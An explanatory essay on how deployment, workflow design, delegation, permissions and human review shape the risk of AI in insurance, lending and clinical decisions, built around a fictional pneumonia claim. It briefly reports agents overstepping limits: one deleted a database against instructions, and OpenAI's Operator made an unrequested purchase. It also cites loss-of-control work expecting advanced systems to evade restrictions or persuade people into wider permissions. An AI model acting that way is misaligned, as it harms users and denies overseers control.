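# How deployment and workflow shape the risk of AI in high-stakes human and financial decisions

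## How AI systems enter decisions about people and money

Banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, a job or a benefit. Trading firms let it place orders, and payment companies let it release or block transfers. Organizations have used statistical scoring in such decisions for decades, most familiarly in consumer credit. General-purpose language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, are newer. They can read documents as different as medical files and invoices, and a firm can connect them to its own records and payment systems.

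A wrong decision can start in the model, which may misread a document or invent a fact, or in the process around it, through a missing page, a reviewer with no time or an ineffective appeal. Distinguishing these causes requires a few terms. A *model* is the trained AI before anyone connects it to data, tools or people. An *AI system* is a model together with its instructions, data, tools and interface. A *workflow* is the sequence of steps, taken by people and machines, from a case to a decision and its effects. The *developer* trains the model and offers it to others, and the *deployer* uses an AI system in its own workflow. The system's *deployment context* is what it is used for and the surroundings in which it runs.

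A software vendor often stands between the developer and the deployer, which makes it unclear who is responsible. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing standards give little guidance on where one party's duties end when a system combines parts from several suppliers. They write that this results in "blind spots at integration points".

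### One insurance claim

Suppose that a woman spends four nights in hospital with pneumonia and the hospital bills her insurer $18,000. Her policy covers inpatient care that is medically necessary. The insurer handles 4,000 such claims a day. (The case and its numbers are fictional, and real insurers arrange the steps in different ways.)

The claim arrives as a bill with diagnosis and treatment codes, followed by several hundred pages of records. *AI Medical Record Review* (Mingopoulos, 2026), a sponsored article for the software vendor Wisedocs, describes products that take in medical records, billing files, examination reports and correspondence, then sort them and remove duplicates. As an advertisement, it is a fair guide to what such products are for but poor evidence of how well they work. At this step, the insurer chooses whether to give the model the whole record or only the codes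 and the discharge summary, which costs less. If the night nurse's note of a dangerously low oxygen level is left out, no later model can consider it, however capable. All 4,000 claims go through intake, but a clerk opens only the files that the software marks as unreadable, and a patient who has never seen a page cannot object when it is left out.

The model writes a one-page summary of the patient's records for a nurse who works for the insurer. She can open the original records with a click and correct the summary. But a nurse who reviews 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so she is more likely to check what the summary says than to look for what it omits. The insurer decides whether each sentence links to its source and how many files the nurse must review each day. Patients normally never see the summary, so they can contest it only by contesting the resulting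 decision.

The next step is to judge whether the stay was necessary. The model might produce a score, such as a 35% chance that the stay meets the insurer's clinical criteria, or a written recommendation, such as to deny the claim because one night of observation would have been enough. Someone has to choose a cut-off before a score can affect the claim. If the insurer sends claims below 30% towards denial, this patient's claim goes through. If it raises the cut-off to 40%, the same claim is sent towards denial, even though the model hasn't changed. The nurse may overrule the software, but small office rules can affect whether she does. If the insurer asks her for a written reason only when she disagrees, agreeing takes less work. This incentive adds to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

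If 3,600 of the day's claims now go straight to payment and the other 400 go to ten doctors, forty each, the software can approve claims alone but cannot deny them alone. An insurer could just as easily use the same model and scores to deny claims automatically and require a doctor's signature for large payments. The doctors provide *human review*, a check by a person who can change or stop the AI's output before it takes effect. Whether each doctor has time to check forty files a day properly is a staffing question.

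To pay a claim, the AI system needs a connection to the insurer's payment ledger. Such tools and resources are its *affordances*. Its *permissions* are the actions it may take with them without asking, such as releasing any payment up to $5,000. An AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, rather than only answering questions, is an *agent*. A wrong denial is much more serious than a wrong payment, which the insurer can often recover from the hospital's next settlement. The denial leaves the patient with an $18,000 bill, and she may put off her follow-up scan because of it.

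The patient can appeal if the denial letter gives a reason she can answer and a deadline she can meet. The outcome depends on who reviews the appeal and what they read. A doctor who checks the original record may find the nurse's note that the summary left out. The same model, given the same summary, will probably produce the same result, and so may a different model working from the same incomplete file. Mistakes that several systems make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*, and a second opinion from one of those systems won't catch them. The number of successful appeals also understates the insurer's errors, because it leaves out patients who gave up and paid.

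A better model would misread fewer scans, write a fuller summary and judge necessity more soundly, but the lost page, the cut-off, the eight minutes and the circular appeal would remain.

### Degrees of delegation

Deployers give AI systems more control at some steps of a workflow than at others. The simplest way to tell how much control a system has at a given step is to ask what happens if nobody in the workflow acts.

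| Degree | What the AI system does with the claim | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Writes a summary or a letter and leaves the judgement to a person | No decision follows |
| Recommends | Proposes payment or denial, with reasons | The claim waits |
| Decides subject to veto | Sets the outcome, which a person can stop within, say, 24 hours | The decision takes effect |
| Acts alone | Pays or denies at once; people look at samples or complaints later | The decision has already taken effect |

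The sharpest change comes when a system goes from recommending decisions to making them subject to a reviewer's veto. A decision that would have waited for a busy or absent reviewer now takes effect without review.

The degree of delegation in practice may also differ from the degree on paper. If doctors accept 99 of every 100 recommendations after a few seconds each, the software is deciding subject to veto, whatever the procedure manual calls it. More delegation is not always worse, though. Nobody can review a card payment by hand in the second or two that a shopper will wait, and leaving a valid claim in a queue for six weeks also harms the patient. The insurer in the example deliberately mixes degrees by letting its system approve claims on its own but only recommend denials.

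### What makes a decision high-stakes

A *high-stakes decision* is one that can seriously affect a person's health, rights, livelihood or money, or a firm's solvency. The stakes depend on how severe the harm is and also on whether it can be reversed. Refusing someone a cancer drug is more serious than refusing them a second pair of glasses. A bank can reopen a loan application next month, but a family that lost the house in the meantime does not get it back. A trading program can lose enough in minutes to ruin its owner, and the other parties to the trades have no duty to return the money.

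Software differs from staff most in the number of people an error can affect. A claims reviewer who misapplies a rule affects only her own files, while a model that misapplies it does so in every file the insurer sends through it, so a decision that looks minor in one case can be serious across many. A uniform error is also easier to fix, because an auditor who finds it can correct it everywhere at once and trace the people it affected, which is much harder with the scattered errors of two hundred employees. The stakes are also higher when a decision is hard to contest. A job applicant whose CV was filtered out usually does not know that software made the choice, or why.

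How severe and irreversible a harm would be depends largely on what is being decided. The deployer has much more control over how many cases pass through one system and how easily a person can challenge the result. In safety engineering, risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so a high-stakes decision can carry a small risk if errors are rare and someone catches them in time.

### Capability thresholds and what they leave open

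Companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models mostly use a different measure of danger. Their safety frameworks rest on *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The thresholds mainly cover abilities that help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that limits on risk itself, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, would be more principled. But they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base such decisions on, and thought developers could test abilities with more confidence. They advised companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely primarily on those thresholds.

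Capability thresholds make sense for weapons, because the ability to give expert help is a large part of the danger. They transfer badly to the pneumonia claim. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are a proxy for risk, often neglect context, and are poorly suited to harms that a model's test performance does not reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights. They contrast this approach with aviation, where the US standard for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is at most one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit applies to a particular machine in a particular use. A capability threshold gives an insurer no comparable figure for how many wrong denials per thousand would be too many. A model well below every weapons threshold could still cut thousands of people off from care if it were used in a badly built workflow. Koessler and colleagues note that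 the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in 2024, leave room for thresholds based on deployment context. Developers' usage policies also put conditions on some sensitive uses, but how to judge an ordinary decision workflow remains a separate question.

### How reliable current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, whereas most AI tests look for the hardest problem a model can solve. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and when models had to answer every variant correctly on every repeated run, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100%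 when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently.

These error rates do not carry over directly to office work. The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often a model makes mistakes on everyday material. It may understate the risk of error in a claim file, which runs to hundreds of pages and where each reading can affect the next. If a claim depended on ten readings, each 97% reliable and independent of the others, all ten would be right only about 74% of the time. At 4,000 claims a day, over 1,000 would contain at least one mistake before anyone checked them.

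Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. This is relevant to anyone using a model to read scanned forms, although a picture of coffee mugs differs from a discharge note. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Across the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, which suggests that workflow isn't the only thing that matters. Deployers can also test consistency on their own cases. One part of the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, checks whether a model's decision holds when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. An insurer could do the same by asking a model whether a patient's stay was necessary and then whether it was unnecessary.

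A wrong answer does more damage when nothing marks it as doubtful, so it matters whether a model guesses or admits that it does not know. To measure this, the firm puts 3,000 factual questions to each model, once and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The measure it calls the hallucination rate has a particular definition, given in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

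hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% in November for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. A year before, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, but it used an older set of questions, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is.

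The model that answers the most questions correctly can also give more wrong answers than a more cautious one. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it gets about 12% wrong, with the other 9% partly answered or left open. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort gets about 58% right and only about 4.5% wrong, with the rest partly answered or left open. An insurer's choice between them should depend on how its workflow handles unanswered questions. If those files go to a nurse, the cautious model is probably safer. If the software treats a missing answer as missing proof and denies the claim, the model's caution harms the patient. The deployer also chooses the effort setting, which can affect the error rate. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers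 to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort.

All of this concerns recall from memory, whereas a claims system is given the documents. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks, is closer to that work because a model must answer from a long professional document and satisfy every item on a detailed checklist. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4%, in line with the highest results so far. An answer that misses one item earns nothing, even though a nurse with the file open might supply what is missing and make good use of many of the failed answers. Nobody can do this when a system pays or denies claims on its own.

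## The argument that risk belongs to the deployment

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without first specifying where it will run and who will use it. They were criticizing the common habit of treating safety as something a model either has or lacks. Companies did this when they attacked their own models before release to find weaknesses (red teaming), researchers when they patched the training that makes models refuse bad requests, and policymakers when they looked for the amount of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous.

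### What the model cannot see

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email and an honest email from a manager might both tell an employee that a deadline is close and that she should open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model drafting the email doesn't have access to. A developer could prevent this use only by making the model refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defenses at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as the email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses that companies have run for decades. They also argue that a propagandist could create disinformation with a model that never wrote a false sentence, by having it summarize true news stories and adding the misleading context himself.

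Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included nonconsensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example after a reader commented, because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a reasonable tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. A rule inside the model can therefore work without context if refusing too much does little harm.

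The argument applies less directly to an insurance claim. The essay is mainly about misuse, in which it includes students cheating on homework. It says the argument also holds for many accidents, "though less strongly", but leaves that case to others. It excludes overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and says "studying models makes sense" for understanding those harms. A nurse who trusts a bad summary of a patient's file is close to that excluded case.

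The model also lacks context for a different reason in each case. A fraudster hides the malicious attachment on purpose, and no developer can make him reveal it, so missing context is a lasting limit on what a model can do to prevent misuse. The insurer gave its model only the codes and the discharge summary to save money, and could supply the whole file at any time. Missing context in an ordinary workflow like this is a design choice. That is a good reason to examine the workflow, but it doesn't tell us how much a better model would help once it had the full record.

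### Accidents in which every part works

For accidents, the argument comes from system safety engineering, a field much older than language models. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software took the signals to mean that the craft had landed, which is what its engineers had been told such signals meant, and shut down the engines too early. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) uses the crash to distinguish two properties that engineers often confuse. *Reliability* is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, and *safety* is the absence of unacceptable losses. The legs and the software were both reliable, but the spacecraft still crashed. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident* and concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient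 for safety".

A claims office can fail in the same way. Suppose the scanning software drops pages with very little text, as its specification requires, and one of those pages holds the night nurse's short note about the patient's oxygen. The model correctly finds no evidence of a dangerous oxygen level in the pages it receives, and the reviewer correctly confirms that the summary matches those pages. The patient loses her claim even though the software, the model and the reviewer all did what they were supposed to do. Conversely, a model that leaves many files unanswered is unreliable, but the system can still be safe if a nurse reads those files.

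Leveson also describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally stayed on deck to check them, but he had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light to show whether they were closed. The crew had also filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow so the loading ramp could reach the upper car deck at high tide. The car deck had no dividers to hold back the water. A sister ship had sailed the same route with its doors open a few years earlier and arrived without incident.

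The sleeping crewman failed to do his job, but a cheap indicator light might have saved the ship even though he was asleep. Leveson argues that investigators often stop at whichever cause is familiar or convenient. When a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door in flight over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972, its maker, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door rather than the design. An insurer could just as conveniently blame the nurse who clicked "agree". Blaming only the workflow can be the same mistake, because a misreading by the model may also have been necessary for the harm.

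The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two features he thought made a system prone to accidents. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to step in. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems with both features, and that people should not build them where an accident would be extremely serious. He was mainly concerned with failures that combine in unexpected ways, whereas Leveson's approach covers accidents in which every part works.

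Dulac and colleagues think Perrow gave up too soon, because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which means adding parts to back up others. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. Engineers added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, but in 1966 it broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. An insurer could similarly hold each denial for a day before sending the letter. Adding a second model to check the first is closer to redundancy. It adds another part to maintain, may encourage staff to relax, and won't help much if the two models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

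Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another.) They treat a model's results on tests of accuracy, fairness or robustness as evidence about one component. They argue that good results are necessary but do not establish safety on their own. In one of their examples, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A vendor that cites one hospital's results to sell the same software to an insurer relies on similarly insufficient evidence.

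Another of their examples is closer to insurance. A widely used health care model was supposed to find the patients who most needed extra care, and its developers used patients' past medical costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model could predict costs perfectly and still underestimate those needs. It is hard to say whether the fault lay in the model or in the deployment, because the mistake was deciding what the score should mean.

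System safety engineers start from the losses they want to prevent and work backwards to the conditions that could lead to them, which they call *hazards*. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recommends looking for hazards in the whole system rather than in its components, partly because a developer rarely controls all the conditions that lead to an accident. For the insurer, one loss is that a patient goes without care, and one hazard is that a denial takes effect while pages are missing from the file. A possible safeguard is to block every denial until the number of pages received matches the number the hospital sent. We can tell that this check would help without knowing how accurate the model is. Leveson's method for this kind of analysis is called STPA. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites a trial on an AI system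 in which STPA found causes that less structured methods can miss.

Most of the evidence in this tradition comes from accident investigations. These prove that sound parts can combine to cause a disaster, and they suggest where to look for risks. They cannot establish what share of harmful AI decisions arise this way, because they leave out cases that ended safely, such as the thousands of ferry crossings without an accident.

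### Limiting what a system can reach

What an AI agent can affect depends on what its deployer has connected it to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, built a framework around this fact to address loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. They focus on conditions outside the model that people can already control, namely its deployment context, affordances and permissions. For now, they set aside measuring a model's capabilities (what it can do at its best) and propensities (what it tends to do in real use), because researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what each consists of and at what level it becomes dangerous.

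Within a deployment context, risk depends on the system's use as well as its environment. An AI system that transliterates an army's archives and one that helps aim its weapons both operate in a military environment, but a malfunction in the archive system is far less serious. What an agent can do depends on both its affordances and its permissions. For example, it can post on a social media site only if it can reach the site and has permission to post there. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to ask whether the task requires each affordance, list everything the affordance would make possible, and then grant only the permissions the task needs. Computer security specialists call this last rule the *principle of least privilege*.

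The insurer's model may need access to the payment ledger to check whether a bill has already been paid. Read-only access is enough for that, while full access would also let the model release money. If the model is only supposed to recommend denials, the insurer can give it no means of sending denial letters. These limits hold however good or bad the model's judgement is, and an engineer can verify them in an afternoon. Claims about how a model will behave are much harder to verify.

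The framework was designed for much larger harms than a denied claim. Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for events serious enough to count in US national risk planning. They discuss two real incidents that do not meet that threshold. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They call such events "deviations" and leave them out of the rest of their analysis, although these are the events a bank or an insurer is most likely to face. They also argue for narrower permissions without measuring their effect. Researchers have begun to test agents under more realistic conditions, including in a simulated Hong Kong asset manager.

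### Influence and consequence

After setting a system's permissions, a deployer must still decide how closely people should watch it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a grid for making this decision. They hold that risk arises from using an AI system for a particular decision, not from the system itself. They rate each use by the output's influence (how much weight it carries compared with other evidence) and the decision's consequence (what could happen if it is wrong).

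| Influence of the AI system | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

They adapted the grid from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to AI in drug applications. In January 2025 it announced draft guidance for judging a model's credibility in a particular "context of use" (FDA, 2025), and the law firm Sterne Kessler notes that the draft also assesses risk by influence and consequences.

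Kandikatla and Radeljić match each level of risk to a form of oversight. At high risk, a person makes the decision and the AI only supports it (*human-in-command*). At medium and medium-high risk, a person approves each output before it takes effect (*human-in-the-loop*). At lower risk, the system runs by itself while someone monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong (*human-on-the-loop*). They rate bank lending as high risk, predictions of which students may drop out as medium-high, and patient scheduling as low to medium. The boundaries between levels are not very firm. They write that credit approval in general typically requires human-in-the-loop review, but they assign the stricter human-in-command to their worked example of a bank loan.

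The grid is a sensible way to start sorting a firm's uses of AI, but it has gaps. Kandikatla and Radeljić have illustrated it with examples but have not tested whether firms that use it make fewer harmful decisions. The grid leaves out the number of decisions, so a scheduling system for one clinic gets the same rating as one for a whole country. The influence rating can also be circular. If a loan officer really makes the final decision, the system's influence may be only medium. That lowers the risk to medium-high and seems to justify lighter oversight, which raises the influence again. A bank can avoid this by rating the influence the system would have if nobody reviewed its output.

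A bigger problem is that a deployer can follow the grid and add a reviewer without knowing whether the reviewer will catch anything. Kandikatla and Radeljić themselves cite the worry that people in the loop become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The grid also gives little weight to the quality of the model. The likelihood of an error is one of three factors in the consequence rating, along with its severity and how easily someone could detect it in time. A lender whose model is wrong 1% of the time could easily end up in the same box as one whose model is wrong 10% of the time.

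### Counting the harm

A simple calculation brings the missing quantities together:

expected harm = decisions × AI error rate × share of errors not caught × share not reversed × cost of each

An error is "caught" if someone corrects it before the decision takes effect, and "reversed" if someone corrects it afterwards, for instance on appeal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an insurer handles 100,000 claims. It can buy a model that gets 2% of them wrong, but its hurried reviewers would catch only 30% of the errors, so 1,400 of the 2,000 errors would get through. If it instead buys a cheaper model that gets 4% wrong and spends the savings on reviewers who catch 80% of the errors, 800 of the 4,000 would get through. If appeals later reversed half of the uncaught errors in each case, and every remaining error cost a patient $18,000, the total harm would be $12.6 million with the more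 accurate model and $7.2 million with the less accurate one.

The worse model wins here only because its reviewers are so much better. With twice the error rate, they have to catch more than 65% of its errors to come out ahead. And nothing forces the insurer to choose between a good model and good review, as all four combinations show:

| Uncaught errors per 100,000 claims | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 80% |
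|---|---|---|
| Model wrong 4% of the time | 2,800 | 800 |
| Model wrong 2% of the time | 1,400 | 400 |

An insurer that starts with 2,800 uncaught errors could avoid 1,400 of them with the better model alone or 2,000 with better review alone. Doing both would avoid 2,400 rather than 3,400, because reviewers cannot catch an error that the model no longer makes. The risk therefore cannot be split into fixed percentages for the model and the deployment. The factors multiply, and bringing any of them to zero would remove all of the harm. An insurer can only work out how much the harm would fall if it changed one factor, given the state of the others.

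In a fixed workflow, halving the model's error rate halves the harm, which is a strong argument for better models. But workflows often take on more cases when models improve. If the insurer in the bottom right of the table had started with the 4% model and 100,000 claims, then used the 2% model on a million claims with review that caught the same share of errors, uncaught errors would rise from 800 to 4,000, and the harm would be five times as great.

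That result can mislead because clerks used to decide the other 900,000 claims. If they got 6% of them wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those errors, 10,800 errors got through, bringing the total across all million claims to 11,600. Moving every claim to the AI system would cut that total by about two-thirds, even though the harm done by AI would grow fivefold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that developers measure this *marginal risk*, the harm a new technology adds to what already exists, when deciding how openly to release a model. The same measure would help an insurer decide how many claims to automate.

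The formula is also too simple, because its factors affect one another. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, and the mistakes that a better model still makes may be harder to spot. If the insurer replaced its 4% model with the 2% model and its reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 60% as a result, 800 errors would still get through. The catch rate could also fall if the volume rose and the number of reviewers didn't. Kroll and colleagues criticize organizations that multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the tiny result, which gives a false sense of control, especially when the manufacturer supplies the numbers and assumes that everyone will keep following procedures. A deployer should therefore measure the catch rate on its own files and measure it again whenever the model changes.

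The calculation misses some harms. If the model judges an incomplete file correctly, a test of the model will record no error, but the patient still loses her claim. To include this harm, the insurer has to count wrong decisions as well as wrong outputs. An average harm per error also hides the difference between a thousand small overcharges and one patient who dies after a denial.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) addresses that last problem with a related calculation. For each request to an AI system, it adds up the costs of running the model, retrying and human review, plus the probability of each type of failure times the loss it causes. It then subtracts this total from the value of the work done. Harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a severe clinical error, are left out of the total and given a maximum permitted probability instead, so low costs cannot offset them. Only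 systems that stay within these limits compete on value. The framework is a proposal, and its probabilities already reflect the whole system, including any review. Unlike the simpler formula, it includes the cost of catching errors. At eight minutes per file, checking 100,000 claims takes more than 13,000 hours of a nurse's time.

### What the model brings with it

The model still matters. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), Cullen replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had not rejected model-level measures entirely. They wrote that red teaming and alignment were not useless, although their title can be read as making the stronger claim.

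One reason to work on the model itself is that some dangers are present wherever it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish the "downstream" safety of a system in a particular use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, from "upstream" concerns that do not depend on any one application. Their examples of upstream concerns are a model's ability to evade human control and its ability to explain how to make bombs. An insurer that installs a general-purpose model to read medical files also gets these abilities, and it is badly placed to find or remove them. Ordinary errors spread in the same way. If a model tends to misread handwritten doses, every hospital and insurer that uses it will have the problem. The developer can fix it for all of them at once, which may be the only realistic protection for a small clinic.

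A model's dispositions also affect whether the limits placed on it work. Operator made its purchase even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible actions, and the system that deleted a database had received an instruction that should have prevented the deletion. Both limits depended on the model complying. A firm can set a stronger limit by withholding the payment card or the power to delete, but an agent needs some access to do useful work. Stix and colleagues expect that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them wider permissions, or get around restrictions in unforeseen ways. They call a framework based on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal", and offer their own as a complement to use while the science develops.

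Capability also affects which workflows deployers adopt. No sensible insurer would let a model settle claims by itself if it got a third of them wrong, but at a 2% error rate, removing the reviewers becomes attractive. Without reviewers, the 2% model lets through 2,000 errors per 100,000 claims, compared with 800 for the 4% model with careful reviewers. The deployer's decision to remove the reviewers increased the harm, but it would not have made that decision without the better model. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow. As models improve, companies and governments will gain more from using them in complex, high-stakes settings with broad permissions, and will give up more by keeping the limits that protect people today.

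In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard advanced AI as a transformative technology. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast AI affects society more than progress in capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and drug companies find better ways to run them. They treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defenses and call society's resilience the most neglected part.

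Their essay announces a new research organization, STABL, and sets out its founders' worldview, so it is a forecast, not evidence about insurance claims or loans. It is also about the pace of change, and slow change is not always safe. An insurer can switch to a new model in a day but take years to redesign its appeals process, so the new model runs under procedures designed for the old one.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. It is easy to check whether a bill has been paid, but whether a patient needed a fourth night in hospital is a matter of judgement, and often nobody can confirm the answer later. An insurer that extends a bill-checking model to decisions about hospital stays because of its excellent test scores may be relying on an ability that those tests did not measure.

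## Experiments with people who decide with AI advice

Deployers rarely know how many of the AI's errors their reviewers catch, because in ordinary work nobody can say which outputs were wrong. Experimenters therefore use cases with known answers. They attach AI advice to each case, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Medicine suits this method because a panel of doctors can agree in advance on the right answer to a written case.

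### Errors planted on purpose

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Every doctor had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed ones 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

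Those averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases where it was wrong. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better with none.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

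| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of images, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

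Pathologists did much better than the readers in the mammogram study when they faced errors the AI had made itself. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without help from a model called PulmoFoundation. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 32 readings, the pathologists' accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer. In 12 of those, they had adopted its mistake outright, which amounts to 10% of the model's errors. They did not necessarily catch the other 90%, because the count leaves out readings where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

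Several differences could explain the gap. Experimenters plant many errors and choose them to mislead, while the lung model's errors came up about once in 44 readings. The tasks and the readers also differed. An insurer therefore can't use either figure to estimate how often its nurses catch a bad summary. It could run its own experiment by adding files with known errors to the nurses' queue and holding back the resulting decisions.

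### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers in aviation were the first to describe automation bias. Accepting advice is often sensible, so this bias isn't necessarily a sign of laziness. A doctor who is right 75% of the time will be right 90% of the time if she adopts every suggestion from a system that is right 90% of the time, but she will catch none of the system's mistakes. That may satisfy a hospital that wants better diagnoses on average, but not one that relies on her as a safeguard against those mistakes.

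Both effects appeared in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes. Correct AI advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise that much). Incorrect advice made people much less accurate than they were without advice. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The last finding fits the case of the insurer's nurse, who can check a sentence against its source far more easily than she can look for omissions.

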